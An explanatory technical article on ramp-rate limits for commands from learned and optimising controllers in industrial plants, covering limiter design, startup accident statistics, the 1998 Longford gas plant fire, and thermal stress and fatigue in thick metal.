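# Rate limits on the commands of learned controllers, and how transitions damage industrial equipment

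## What a rate limit is and where it sits between a controller and the equipment

A rate limit, also called a ramp-rate limit or slew-rate limit, is a cap on how fast a controller may change a command, expressed in units per second or per control step. A command is any value that the controller sends out, such as a valve position, a pump speed or a target temperature. Industrial equipment needs rate limits because a machine that is safe in each of two steady conditions can still be damaged while moving between them. The steady conditions before and after a change are called endpoints, and the transition path is the sequence and timing of the conditions between them. For example, a thick steel vessel may stay at 50 °C or at 300 °C for years without harm, but whether it survives many changes between those temperatures depends largely on how long each change takes.

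A learned controller gets its rule for choosing commands from data or from trial and error. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which software tries commands, receives a numerical reward for the result and adjusts its rule to collect more reward. The wider term "optimising controller" covers any controller, learned or not, that picks commands by maximising or minimising a stated objective. If that objective counts only the starting and final states, an abrupt change between them scores the same as a gradual one.

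### The chain from sensor to metal

Sensors measure temperatures, pressures and flows. A controller compares the measurements with its targets and sends a command. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor drive, turns the command into motion, and the motion changes the heat and pressure acting on the fluid and the surrounding metal.

Most plants split the controller into layers. In the bottom layer, each loop holds one measurement at a target value, the setpoint. The usual loop is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which computes its output from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) puts these loops at the base of the automation hierarchy and notes that many reinforcement-learning methods add to the PID loop rather than replace it.

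The output of one loop can also be the setpoint of another. The manual page for Rockwell Automation's *Enhanced PID (PIDE)*, a common industrial PID block, gives the example of a tank with a steam jacket. One loop reads the temperature of the liquid and outputs a setpoint for steam flow. A second loop reads the steam flow and moves the valve. The second loop has to respond faster than the first so that it can correct a drop in steam before the liquid cools.

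A learned controller can join this chain at several points, and the choice strongly affects what its abrupt moves can reach. At the mild end, *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and ventilation control, describes agents that only adjust the three gains of an existing PID loop and never send an actuator command. At the other end, Spielberg, Tulsyan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control*, used the agent's action directly as the plant input, so the neural network itself set the steam flow on a simulated paper machine.

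Supervisory control lies between these two. The learned part picks setpoints, and the ordinary loops below carry them out. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a real deployment in the heating network of a research factory, which has two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store. Every 180 seconds the agent overwrites the supervisory rules on the programmable logic controller (PLC, the industrial computer that runs the plant's control logic), while the PLC's local control still sequences the pumps and valves. The agent can switch each heat producer off or run it at one of two predefined temperature setpoints, so every setpoint change is a jump, and any ramping has to happen below the agent.

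Large language models are starting to be used in the same position. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), a language model proposes two purity setpoints for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. Accepted setpoints pass through a rate limiter to an unchanged regulatory layer, and the model never commands an actuator directly.

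The limiter, the logic that enforces a rate limit before the command reaches the equipment, can likewise sit in more than one place. A support post from Siemens (2022) offers the company's ramp block for use either between the setpoint source and the PID controller or between the PID controller and the actuator. A limiter on the setpoint smooths planned changes but still lets the loop, and therefore the valve, react quickly to a disturbance. A limiter on the controller's output caps the speed of the valve command whatever the cause, even when a fast correction would be right.

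A third place for a rate limit is further down, in the settings of an output channel. Rockwell Automation's *Ramp Rate too high* describes the ramp rate there as the maximum speed at which the output may change. The same setting can trigger an alarm. It can also control how the output moves to a preset value after the controller has faulted and stopped running its logic, when a limiter inside the learned controller's own software could do nothing.

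### The limiter, exactly

At each control step the limiter receives a requested command and computes the command that it will pass on:

$$u_k = u_{k-1} + \mathrm{clip}\big(r_k - u_{k-1},\; -R_{down}\,\Delta t,\; +R_{up}\,\Delta t\big)$$

Here $r_k$ is the command the controller requests at step $k$, $u_k$ is the command the limiter sends on, and $u_{k-1}$ is the command it sent one step earlier. The time between steps is $\Delta t$ seconds. $R_{up}$ and $R_{down}$ are the largest permitted rates of increase and decrease, both positive, in command units per second. The clip function returns its first argument if it lies between the two bounds, and the nearer bound otherwise. MathWorks' *Rate Limiter*, a block in the company's simulation software, states the same rule as three cases, with the falling limit written as a negative number.

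A rate limiter compares each request with its own previous output. A programmer can easily make the mistake of comparing it with the previous request instead. If the request then jumps and stays at its new value, the output changes only a little at the first step, but at the second step the two requests are equal, the difference is zero, and the full jump goes through. The mistake delays the jump by one step without limiting its size. In the correct version, the output falls behind the request and changes at a fixed slope until the two are equal again, as Plexim's *Rate Limiter* describes for a similar block.

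Increases and decreases have separate limits because they rarely do the same harm. Adding fuel quickly poses different risks from cutting it quickly, and an operator will often want the cut to be fast. Heating the inner face of a thick wall produces the opposite stress from cooling it. Opening a valve into an empty pipe also poses different risks from closing it against moving liquid.

The effect of a rate limit also depends on the step length $\Delta t$. With a limit of 2% per second and a step of one second, a command can move 2 percentage points per step. In a supervisory layer that acts every 180 seconds, as the heating-network agent does, the same limit allows 360 points per step, which is more than the whole range of any valve, so it doesn't prevent the command from jumping. The limiter therefore has to run at the speed of the fast loops, or the designer has to cap the change per step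 at a size that is safe as a sudden jump.

### A valve from 20% to 80%

Suppose a valve is 20% open and a controller requests 80%. With an upward limit of 2% per second, the valve command rises at a constant rate and reaches 80% after 30 seconds. If the controller withdraws the request after 10 seconds, the command has reached 40% and starts back down immediately. With a downward limit of 10% per second, it returns to 20% two seconds later.

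Many engineers would instead use a low-pass filter, which smooths a signal by suppressing its fast components. The simplest kind, a first-order filter, moves its output towards the request at a speed equal to the remaining gap divided by a time constant. With a time constant of 10 seconds and a gap of 60 points, the output starts moving at 6% per second, three times the rate limit, and slows as the gap closes.

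| Seconds after the request | Command with a limit of 2% per second | Command with a 10-second filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 30% | 44% |
| 10 | 40% | 58% |
| 20 | 60% | 72% |
| 30 | 80% | 77% |

The filtered command exceeds 2% per second for the first 11 seconds and covers 40 of the 60 points in that time. The filter smooths the move but doesn't cap its speed, which grows with the size of the request. A move from fully closed to fully open would start at 10% per second. Lengthening the time constant to 30 seconds would make the 60-point move start at 2% per second, but the command would then take about 90 seconds to come within 3 points of its target. A larger request would still exceed the limit.

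The filter handles small, fast jitter better than the limiter does. A command that alternates every second between 50% and 51% moves at only 1% per second, so the limiter passes it unchanged and does not reduce the wear it causes. Over an hour, the command's travel, which is the total distance it moves in both directions, adds up to 3,600 percentage points, or 36 full strokes of the valve.

### Other restrictions that resemble a rate limit

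A position limit restricts the value of a command but not how fast it changes. A valve with position limits of 10% and 90% may still jump from one to the other. Position limits are common in work on learned controllers. To keep their agent within its range, Spielberg and colleagues shrank the training signal as the command approached either end. On the paper machine, the range was 0 to 100, and the trained controller still left it when tracking the largest of a set of targets outside its training interval. A separate clamp after the network would have stopped that. Rate limits involve the same choice between teaching a limit and enforcing it.

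A deadband makes a controller ignore small errors. In the Rockwell Automation block, the output doesn't change while the error is within a set distance of zero. This reduces the jitter that a rate limit lets through, but it doesn't limit large, sudden moves.

Speed of change has no useful meaning for equipment that is either on or off, so the corresponding restriction is a minimum time between switches. Lademann and colleagues discuss heat and power units whose manufacturer specifies an average runtime of at least three hours. The deployment applied a stricter rule by removing the "off" choice from the agent's options until a unit had run for three hours.

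A move penalty is a term in a controller's objective that counts against changes to its command. The model predictive controller that Rosenthal used for comparison, which plans its moves by optimising over a model of the plant, has such penalties. They discourage large moves but do not rule them out, so the optimiser still makes one whenever the expected gain exceeds the penalty.

Real installations combine several of these limits. In *Narrow and Deep* (2026), a language-model agent may change setpoints on a test plant that dries air with commercial equipment. Each write has to pass checks on its absolute value, the size of the step, the total change within an hour, the cumulative change, the time since the last change, and whether a person has recently written to the plant. The system refuses a write that fails, whereas a limiter would carry out part of the move. Refusal leaves the plant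 at a setpoint that somebody has already accepted, but the agent has to handle getting none of the change it requested.

### An old and ordinary device

None of this began with machine learning. *Control Valve Movement Limitations* (1975), an essay in the journal *Measurement + Control*, starts from the observation that every control system faces constraints on both the size of its corrections and the rate at which it can apply them. It adds that control gets worse when a severe disturbance pushes the system against those constraints, which is when the plant can least afford it. (A limiter can even make a stable loop oscillate, a problem for a later section.)

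An early rate-limiting filter for the temperature control of a distillation column let the controller change its manipulated variable instantly by a set amount, and beyond that only at a fixed rate, because a faster change would have seriously disturbed another process. A ramp block in an ABB motor drive works similarly. It passes changes within a set step straight through and applies larger ones as that step followed by a ramp, with separate values for increases and decreases.

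Standard controllers now include rate limiting as a setting. NI's *Control Output Rate Limiting* justifies it on the grounds that a large change of setpoint can cause a very large change in controller output, which wears actuators and can create sudden demands for power. Emond reports in a trade article, *Three alternative approaches to better loop control*, that most industrial control systems have built-in ramp blocks, which people use to avoid overshoot, respect thermal, mechanical or electrical limits, and smooth the change from one operating point to another. He thinks there is a better tool for each of these jobs. He argues that a ramp, wherever it is placed, will not prevent overshoot in a process that does not settle by itself.

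An available rate limit may not be switched on, however. In the older Rockwell Automation PID block, the output rate limit defaults to zero, which turns it off. A negative entry, which could be a typing error, also turns it off, though the block raises a status flag. Rockwell Automation's *PPID CV output processing and ROC limits* describes a newer block with separate limits for rising and falling output, where zero again means no limit. Rockwell Automation's *Rate Limiter (RLIM)* describes a stand-alone limiter in which zero is an ordinary value for the maximum rate and would apparently hold the output still. An engineer who moves between these blocks has to remember what zero means in each.

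The limits also don't apply in certain modes. A small Omron temperature controller can limit how fast its output changes to, for example, 5% per second. According to *Setting the Width of MV Variation*, a section of its manual, this limit does not operate in manual mode, during automatic tuning, or when the controller switches to a preset output after a sensor error. The last exception is awkward because a large jump is likely when a sensor fails.

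A rate limit is cheap, familiar and well defined. It is harder to know when speed does harm and how an optimiser will respond to the limit. Large strain cycles such as starts and stops can crack metal after a fairly small number of repetitions, which engineers call low-cycle fatigue, and faster temperature changes generally make each cycle more severe. But some machines also have an exclusion zone, a range of speed or load in which they may not run steadily and which they must cross quickly, so a limit that is too tight causes damage by slowing the crossing. Most of the accident evidence on when speed does harm comes from plants run by people and conventional automation. An optimiser might plan around the limit, change its command as fast as the limit allows at every step, or find a harmful path that never exceeds it.

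## What the accident record says about transitions

Safety authorities often describe startup as the most dangerous part of a plant's life, and they have statistics to support this. People tend to treat those statistics as evidence for three different claims. The first is that accidents happen more often during transitions than during steady running. The second is that the transition path caused the accidents, so the same plant would have avoided them on a different path between the same endpoints. The third is that the speed of the transition caused them, and only this claim would directly justify a rate limit. The evidence all comes from conventionally run plants, and it is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the third.

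### Two old figures

The two most quoted figures on transitions appear in *CSB Investigations of Incidents during Startups and Shutdowns*, a short digest from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. Incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operation, and 50% of incidents in refining occur during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. Both figures come from sources older than the digest.

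The Board took the fivefold figure from a 1995 book of guidelines by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry-sponsored body. The book cites a 1992 list of large property losses by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan. The figure is therefore based on accidents from 1992 or earlier whose losses were large enough to be listed.

The Board cites "a 2010 study of incidents in the refining industry" for the 50% figure. The source is *Tame Your Transient Operations*, an article in the magazine Chemical Processing by Scott Ostrowski and Kelly Keim of ExxonMobil Chemical, who did not count any incidents for it. The article describes a method for finding hazards in operating procedures. It opens by stating that a typical refinery or petrochemical plant spends less than 10% of its time in transient operations but has more than 50% of its incidents during them. Ostrowski and Keim cite three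 1998 articles by I. M. Duguid, a safety consultant, for this statement.

*Why 10% of Your Operations Cause 50% of Your Safety Incidents*, an analyst's blog post from LNS Research, also traces the statistic to 500 incidents collected in 1996. It notes that dozens of conference presentations have since repeated the figure and that newer data to validate it are not readily available. It reports an industry consensus that the figure is about right, though some of that consensus may come from the presentations.

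If 10% of operating time holds 50% of the incidents, the hourly rate during transitions is nine times the rate in normal running:

$$\frac{0.50/0.10}{0.50/0.90} = \frac{5}{0.556} = 9$$

Dividing 50 by 10 gives only five because it compares an hour of transition with the plant's average hour, which already includes transitions. The result depends heavily on the share of time, which is the weaker of the two inputs. With the same 50% of incidents, transitions would be four times as dangerous per hour as other operation if they took 20% of the time, and 19 times as dangerous if they took 5%. None of these sources gives measured operating hours.

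### What later counts add

Newer data come from Duguid (2008), *Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries*, which extended his own database to 1,000 incidents and found that 45% of them happened when the plant was not in normal operation. The share was 37% for incidents before 1970, then 50%, 47% and 42% in the next three decades, and 47% for 2000 to 2005. The first and last periods each contain less than half as many incidents as any of the decades between them, so the low early figure means little. If the share is 45% instead of 50%, and plants are still assumed to spend 10% of their time outside normal operation, the hourly incident rate during that time is about seven times the rate in normal operation.

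A separate count by two insurance engineers gives more detail. Jarvis and Goddard (2017), in *An Analysis of Common Causes of Major Losses*, reviewed 100 fires and explosions at onshore oil, gas and petrochemical sites between 1996 and 2015, each of which cost more than $50 million. They separated mechanical integrity failures, in which corrosion or a leaking joint let the contents out, from everything else. Their percentages convert into these counts:

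| State of the plant | Mechanical integrity failures | Other losses | All losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 31 | 5 | 36 |
| Maintenance | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| Non-routine or infrequent operation | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Abnormal or unplanned operation | 3 | 14 | 17 |
| Total | 43 | 57 | 100 |

The last two states, which Jarvis and Goddard together call transient, account for 47 of the 100 losses. Duguid's 45% also includes maintenance, and by that definition Jarvis and Goddard's figure would be 64. In both counts, the share of accidents outside normal running is far out of proportion to the time that plants spend there.

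Startup accounts for 19 of the 100 losses. The Board's digest also attributes to the Center for Chemical Process Safety a finding that most incidents occur during startup, which this count doesn't support, at least for very expensive accidents. The count is more consistent with the fivefold rate. With 19 losses in startup and 36 in normal running, the rate would be five times higher in startup if plants spent about one hour starting up for every nine or ten hours of normal running. Plants that run for years between major shutdowns spend a much smaller share of their time starting up, so the true ratio is probably higher than five.

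Planned shutdowns account for none of the 100 losses, although they take equipment through many of the same temperatures and pressures as startups, in reverse. This suggests that change alone is not the danger. Startups are probably more dangerous because they put heat and flammable material into equipment that people have just opened, repaired or reconnected, while shutdowns remove both. The absence of shutdowns is also partly due to classification, because Jarvis and Goddard count unplanned shutdowns separately. Their table lists four losses after power failures and two after equipment trips.

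Definitions also inflate the transient share of losses. Ostrowski and Keim, in Chemical Processing, count runaway reactors and losses of containment as transient operations, although these are accidents already under way. A plant that fails during steady running can therefore be classed as transient because it failed. Leaving out all 17 abnormal and unplanned cases removes this effect and leaves 30 losses during non-routine operations and 36 during normal running. If plants spent one hour on non-routine operations for every nine of normal running, the hourly rate of losses would be 7.5 times higher during non-routine operations.

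Clarke (2022) says in *The Hazards of Transient Operations* that transient operations account for the "vast percentage" of losses, which is too strong. The paper describes a review of 140 losses but takes its percentages from the earlier 2016 analysis, in which failures of operation caused 57% of losses and 63% of those happened in transient states. Failures of operation in transient states therefore caused 36% of all losses. The claim that accidents cluster in transitions still holds as a statement about rates per hour.

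### The causes behind the startup cases

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board illustrates its figures with three accidents, and a fast command doesn't appear in its account of any of them.

At a BP Amoco plastics plant in Augusta, Georgia, in 2001, a failed startup sent an unusually large amount of partly reacted plastic to a catch tank. Over the next 12 hours the material decomposed, foamed up into the connecting pipes, solidified there and plugged the vent line. Gas pressure built up behind the plug, and when workers tried to open a cover, it blew off and killed three of them. At a Bayer CropScience pesticide unit in Institute, West Virginia, in 2008, a vessel exploded in a runaway reaction and killed two people. The company was restarting the unit with a new control system after a long outage, but had not applied its standard pre-startup safety review to that system, tested and calibrated the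 equipment, or adequately trained the operators. At First Chemical in Pascagoula, Mississippi, in 2002, a distillation column had been idle for five weeks with 1,200 gallons of an unstable chemical inside. Steam leaked through manual valves that staff believed had isolated the column and heated the chemical until it exploded, injuring three people.

In Augusta, the path the startup took did matter because it put the material into the tank, but the harm then took half a day to develop. In Pascagoula, the column was idle. A limiter on the control valves would not have affected the plugged vent in Augusta or the leaking manual valve in Pascagoula.

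Clarke's two cases are similar. At Formosa Plastics in Illinois in 2004, an operator who was cleaning one reactor apparently went to the wrong one, bypassed its safety interlock and opened it while it was full of vinyl chloride. Five workers died. At the Williams plant in Geismar, Louisiana, in 2013, staff were replacing a fouled reboiler with a clean spare. A reboiler is a heat exchanger that boils the liquid at the bottom of a column. The spare had filled with liquid propane during 16 months on standby, and its closed propane valves cut it off from the pressure relief system. When somebody opened the hot water to it, the propane expanded, and the vessel burst about three minutes later. Two people died.

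The Geismar accident shows why the path and its speed need separate treatment. The path caused the accident, since the same two endpoints would have been safe if operators had opened the propane valves before the hot water valve. A rule about the order of the valves would therefore have prevented it. A rate limit on the hot water probably would not have, because a closed vessel full of liquid has no room for expansion, and heating it more slowly would mostly have postponed the rupture.

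Larger reviews of causes don't treat speed as a separate cause either. Vaughen (2020), in *Understanding and managing the risk during transient operations*, examined more than 50 incidents chosen because they happened during startups and shutdowns, so they cannot show how common such incidents are. He sorts their causes into two broad groups, weak administrative controls (such as procedures) and engineering controls that fell short in use. A command that changed too fast could belong to either group. He describes haste only in people's decisions, which they made without understanding the hazards. He concludes that a sound equipment-integrity programme or a readiness review before the restart could have reduced the risk in many cases.

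Jarvis and Goddard use finer categories. Of their 57 losses that were not mechanical integrity failures, they trace 25 mainly to operating practices and procedures and 21 to the control of maintenance work. Duguid uses 45 categories of physical cause. Rapid change is not among the nine most frequent, which figure in 83% of his incidents and include runaway reactions, excessive temperatures and unsuitable materials. His database seems to have a code for thermal shock. On the one sheet he prints, two of the 25 incidents have this code, both on catalytic cracking units.

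Duguid comes closest to naming speed as a hazard when he advises plants to warn operators that changing the order or rate of charging reactants can start a runaway. But this advice mostly supports a position limit, because the rate of charging is the value of a flow command. A controller can slowly raise the flow to a dangerous level without breaking a rate limit.

This doesn't show that speed is harmless. The categories are too coarse to detect its effect. An operator who heated a vessel too quickly would probably count as a failure of procedure, and Jarvis and Goddard say that they made no attempt to find root causes. Recording the state of the plant at the moment of failure also hides slow damage. A crack that grew a little at every startup for 20 years may break through during normal running, and it would then count as a mechanical failure in that state. Jarvis and Goddard also report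 eight mechanical failures during startups, when changing conditions exposed weaknesses that steady running had not revealed. These eight give some support to the claim about paths.

### Longford, 1998

The path of the transition plainly mattered in the fire at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Victoria, Australia, on 25 September 1998. The Victorian Coroner's *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery* quotes at length from the findings of the Royal Commission that investigated the fire.

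The plant washed natural gas with oil to remove heavier hydrocarbons. The clean "lean" oil went in cold and came out as "rich" oil, which then had to be heated to drive off light gases. An exchanger called GP905 did part of the heating. Rich oil ran through its tubes and hot lean oil, returning for reuse, ran through the shell around them, so nobody expected the vessel ever to be colder than the surrounding air. O'Meara (2001), in *Impact of the Esso Verdicts on Engineering Practice*, reports that the lean oil normally entered at 230 °C and left at 120 °C, warming the rich oil from 60 °C to 100 °C.

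That morning a tank in the lean-oil circuit overfilled. Its level controller closed a valve to hold back the flow, which reduced the flow through a set of pumps until a low-flow switch stopped them. Each device worked as intended, but together they cut off the heat to GP905 while cold liquid kept running through its tubes. In the Commission's simulation, the vessel reached −20 °C within half an hour and about −48 °C after an hour, and stayed there for the rest of the morning. Ordinary steel becomes brittle at such temperatures and can crack suddenly under a load it would normally carry.

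Operators tried several times to restart the pumps but failed. A neighbouring exchanger, GP922, distorted in the cold and began to leak, and at about 11 a.m. the staff decided to shut the plant down. They then decided to return warm oil to GP922 slowly, with the oil's fired heater unlit, hoping to stop the leak. At about 12.17 p.m. a pump started and some hot oil entered the shell of GP905. The tubesheet, the thick plate that holds the ends of the tubes, began to warm. Stress grew in the weld between the tubesheet and the channel, the chamber at the end of the vessel. At 12.25 the weld cracked and the exchanger broke open. The vapour drifted about 170 metres to some gas-fired heaters and ignited. Two people died and eight were injured.

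People started and stopped the pumps, and no learned controller was involved. The controls combined pneumatic instruments from 1969 with a computerised system that recorded readings from about 30% of the plant's instruments.

Shorter accounts give speed a larger role than the Commission did. The Lloyd's Market Association, an insurers' body, describes a low of −42 °C followed by a "relatively rapid" return to the normal 100 °C. Marsh's *Deethaniser Reboiler Catastrophic Failure* (2023) also gives −42 °C. The six-degree difference from the Commission's figure hardly matters, because the steel was far below its intended range at either temperature. The Commission found that the weld cracked while the metal was still warming, but did not find that the vessel had returned to 100 °C. It attributed the extra stress to a temperature difference between the shell and the channel. Faster heating makes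 that difference larger, by an amount that depends on the thickness and properties of the metal.

Rapid temperature change alone did not break the vessel, however. In the Commission's simulation, the vessel lost nearly 150 °C in its first hour without heat, an average of about 2.5 °C per minute, but for much of that time the steel was still warm enough to be tough. The restart broke it because the steel was already cold.

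### Would a slower restart have saved the vessel?

The heat exchanger GP905 would probably not have broken that day if it had been warmed slowly enough to keep the shell within a few degrees of the channel until both were warm. The Commission concluded that the internal pressure could not have broken GP905 without the added thermal stress, and its metallurgical work put the temperature difference needed at only about 20 °C. Henzell (2018), in *20 years since the Longford explosion*, adds that the failure started at a weld defect that dated from the exchanger's construction in 1969.

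In normal service the lean oil entered the shell at 230 °C at the end where the weld later cracked, and the rich oil left the tubes there at about 100 °C. The exchanger had withstood that difference for nearly 30 years because its steel was warm. A safe restart therefore had to be slow enough to warm the channel out of its brittle range before the difference could grow. With the plant shut down, there was probably little flow through the tubes to carry heat to the channel, so it would have warmed largely by conduction through the metal. The supervisors were right to plan a slow restart, but the weld cracked about eight minutes after the oil began flowing again.

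The operators could most easily control the flow of oil, but slowing the flow does not necessarily slow the heating, because even a trickle of hot oil heats whatever it touches first. Accounts differ on how hot the oil was. Denham, in *Handle with Care*, puts it above 200 °C, while Henzell calls it warm and the Victorian Coroner uses both "warm" and "hot". Either way, a limit on the oil's temperature would have protected the weld better than a limit on its flow. Lowering the pressure first would also have helped. According to O'Meara, the vessel was still at its normal operating pressure, which is why the crack became a violent rupture.

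A rate limiter with no measurement of the metal temperature would have given very little protection. At the 2% per second used in the earlier valve example, a closed oil valve would have opened fully in 50 seconds, about seven minutes before the weld failed. An engineer could have set a limit hundreds of times tighter only by designing for a vessel at −48 °C, which nobody had foreseen. That limit would also have made the plant almost impossible to control in normal operation, so somebody would soon have relaxed it.

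A better limiter would have set its permitted rate by the temperature of the metal and allowed no hot oil below some minimum, but it would have needed a working thermometer. O'Meara reports that the chart recorder for GP905's temperature was out of order that day, and that the instrument could not register temperatures below zero even when it worked. At −48 °C the limiter would have had no reading, or at best one near zero, and its designer would have had to treat both as reasons to stop. The clearest evidence of the cold was the thick ice visible on the pipework, which a controller could not detect.

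Holding the oil back all morning would not have been safe either. The Commission thought that restarting the pumps within a reasonable time of the first trip would probably have saved GP905. Failing that, the operators should have shut off the cold liquid at its source to keep the vessel from becoming so cold. The Commission found that they did neither because their training had never covered the danger and they had no current procedure for a loss of lean oil. Restoring the hot oil promptly was the right command at 8.30 a.m. but the most dangerous one available by noon, and a limiter with a single fixed rate would have handled it identically both times.

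## Damage that grows with the speed of a change

At Longford, the returning oil added stress to the weld by making one part of the exchanger warmer than the part next to it. Engineers can calculate such temperature differences and how they depend on the speed of a change. Speed also affects pressure waves in pipes and flow reversals in compressors, but by different rules, so a rate limit that protects thick steel may not protect a pipeline.

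### Heat in thick metal

Take a flat steel wall of thickness $s$. Hot fluid warms one face at a steady rate $v$, in kelvins per second (a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius), and insulation stops heat from leaving the other face. Heat spreads through the wall according to

$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial t} = a\,\frac{\partial^2 T}{\partial x^2}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, $t$ is time and $x$ is the distance from the insulated face. The thermal diffusivity $a$, in square metres per second, measures how quickly temperature differences even out in the material. Once the warming has settled into a steady pattern, every point in the wall warms at the same rate $v$. The left side of the equation then equals $v$ everywhere, and integrating twice gives a temperature that exceeds that of the insulated face by $v x^2/(2a)$. At the heated surface this lead is $v s^2/(2a)$. Averaged over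 the wall it is $v s^2/(6a)$, so the surface leads the mean temperature by

$$\Delta T = \frac{v s^2}{2a} - \frac{v s^2}{6a} = \frac{v s^2}{3a}$$

The hot surface would expand more than the rest of the wall if it were free, but the cooler metal behind it holds it back and so compresses it. In a wall that cannot bend, the size of the surface stress is

$$\sigma = \frac{E\,\alpha\,\Delta T}{1-\nu}$$

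Here $E$ is Young's modulus, the stiffness of the material, and $\alpha$ is its thermal expansion per kelvin. Poisson's ratio $\nu$, which measures how much the material narrows when stretched, appears because the wall restrains the surface in two directions. During cooling the stress changes sign and puts the surface in tension, which tends to open cracks.

*Analysis to speed up of the start-up of steam boiler OP-380* (Taler, Węglowski and colleagues, 2014) uses a formula of the same form for a boiler. The permissible heating rate is the permissible temperature difference times the diffusivity, divided by a shape factor and by the square of the thickness. With a shape factor of one third, this is the flat-wall formula. The paper's boiler drum, in a power station in Kraków, is 1.8 m across with a wall 100 mm thick. Repeating the integration for a cylinder of those proportions gives a factor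 of 0.35, so the flat-wall formula underestimates the stress there by about 6%. The paper uses the same expression for stress, multiplied by a factor where the shape of the part concentrates it.

As an example, a steel wall 0.1 m thick is warmed by 300 K at two different rates, with $a$ = 0.00001 m²/s, $E$ = 200 GPa, $\alpha$ = 0.000012 per kelvin and $\nu$ = 0.3.

| | At 2 K per minute | At 10 K per minute |
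|---|---|---|
| Duration of the change | 150 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Lead of the surface over the mean | 11 K | 56 K |
| Surface stress during the change | 38 MPa | 190 MPa |
| Thermal stress long before and after | 0 | 0 |

The endpoints are identical, but the faster path produces five times the stress.

The formula has limits that matter for a controller. It does not apply to very short changes, because the temperature difference in this wall builds up with a time constant of about seven minutes. The stress also cannot exceed what an instant jump of the same size would cause, about 3.4 MPa per kelvin. A 10 K jump therefore causes at most 34 MPa, less than the slow ramp causes. A jump of the full 300 K would cause 1,030 MPa if the steel stayed elastic, but ordinary boiler steel would not.

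Taler and colleagues calculated that heating the boiler drum takes about 4,800 seconds under the European boiler standard, which does not provide for jumps in temperature. If the water temperature jumps at the very beginning and then ramps, the warm-up takes about 3,500 seconds and the stress stays within the allowable limit. A plain rate limit would forbid the initial jump and therefore rule out the fastest safe warm-up.

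Thickness matters even more than speed because the temperature difference grows with the square of the thickness. In a solid shaft of radius $R$ that warms from the outside, the surface temperature exceeds the mean by $vR^2/(8a)$. With the same steel properties, a turbine shaft 725 mm in diameter that warms at 2 K per minute reaches a difference of 55 K. Its surface stress is about the same as in the 0.1 m wall at 10 K per minute.

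Slow changes can also cause large temperature differences where heat has to travel a long way. The *CBETA Design Report, Cornell-BNL ERL Test Accelerator* (2017) describes an aluminium heat shield in a particle accelerator that is cooled from one side only. In a simulation of cooling at 4 K per hour, the temperature difference across the shield reached 13 K after 15 hours, and the shield bent by up to 6 mm. Once the shield was fully cold, the difference was 2.2 K.

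### From stress to cracks

A stress of 190 MPa would not normally break sound steel the first time. Low-cycle fatigue needs repetition, and it also needs the metal to yield, meaning that it deforms permanently in each cycle instead of springing back. In the 1950s, Coffin and Manson independently found the relation that now carries their names:

$$\frac{\Delta\varepsilon_p}{2} = \varepsilon'_f\,(2N)^{c}$$

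The left side is half the range of plastic strain in one cycle. Plastic strain is the part of the deformation that does not spring back. $N$ is the number of cycles to failure, and $\varepsilon'_f$ and $c$ are material constants, with $c$ usually between −0.5 and −0.7. If $c$ is −0.6, doubling the plastic strain reduces $N$ to less than a third.

The relation covers only plastic strain, but small elastic cycles can also crack metal after enough repetitions. In those cycles the plastic strain is zero, so the formula wrongly predicts an endless life. Engineers add a separate elastic term to account for them.

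Because of this restriction, the speed of a change affects damage more strongly than it affects stress. Suppose a groove multiplies the stress in the example wall by 2.8, and the wall cools as fast as it warms. At 2 K per minute, the stress at the groove swings over a range of 213 MPa. A steel that yields at 400 MPa stays elastic over a swing of up to about 800 MPa, so the slow cycle causes no repeated plastic strain and practically no low-cycle fatigue. At 10 K per minute, the calculated swing is about 1,070 MPa. The metal at the groove then yields in both tension and compression during every cycle, and low-cycle fatigue limits the number of cycles it can survive.

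### Charts of the life that each start uses

Turbine makers use this calculation to chart the percentage of a rotor's life used by a temperature change of a given size and rate. Grosso, Sansoni and colleagues (2016), in *Influence of Start-up Management on the Residual Life*, built such a chart for the steam turbine of an 800 MW gas-fired plant at Vado Ligure in Italy. For each combination of size and rate, they calculated the temperatures inside the shaft, then the stress, then the local strain at the blade grooves, using the concentration factor of 2.8. They then used fatigue curves for similar steel to find the number of cycles before a crack would form. A change that could happen 10,000 times before a crack forms uses 0.01% of the rotor's life each time.

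They give about 100 °C as the typical difference between the surface and mean temperatures during a start after a weekend, with a stress of about 360 MPa before any stress concentration is included. The simple formula gives 343 MPa with the properties of the example wall. Thermal stress made up about 95% of the total in their calculation, which also included the stresses from rotation and steam pressure.

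A 100 °C change at 250 °C per hour used 0.01% of the rotor's life. A recorded warm start of 170 °C at almost the same average rate used 0.03%. So a rate limit alone doesn't determine the damage per cycle, because a larger change at the same rate lasts longer, which gives a temperature difference more time to build up. EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, likewise lists the rate and size of the temperature change and the shape of the part as causes of stress in boilers.

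In an average year the turbine made 53 hot starts, 123 warm starts and 11 cold starts. Each hot start used 0.005% of its life, each warm start used 0.03%, and each cold start used 0.1%. Together the starts used about 5% of its life per year, and warm starts caused almost three quarters of that. A controller that protected the rotor only during cold starts, the most severe kind, would not prevent most of the damage.

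The charts also let an owner choose a faster rate for rare events. Power Magazine's *Reduce stress with proper on-line rotor temperature monitoring* explains that designers allow fewer cycles for cold starts than for everyday load changes, so they can permit a higher rate for the same temperature change. The charts also mark a forbidden region where tension deep inside the rotor could cause brittle fracture, however few cycles the rotor has been through. The article reports that on Soviet 300 MW turbines, calculated fatigue per transient was up to 100 times greater at plants that ignored rotor temperatures than at plants that used them as feedback. Operators without monitoring usually failed to notice the errors that caused the damage. The factor of 100 is an extreme, not a typical benefit, and it was calculated from temperature records at different plants, not from counts of cracks.

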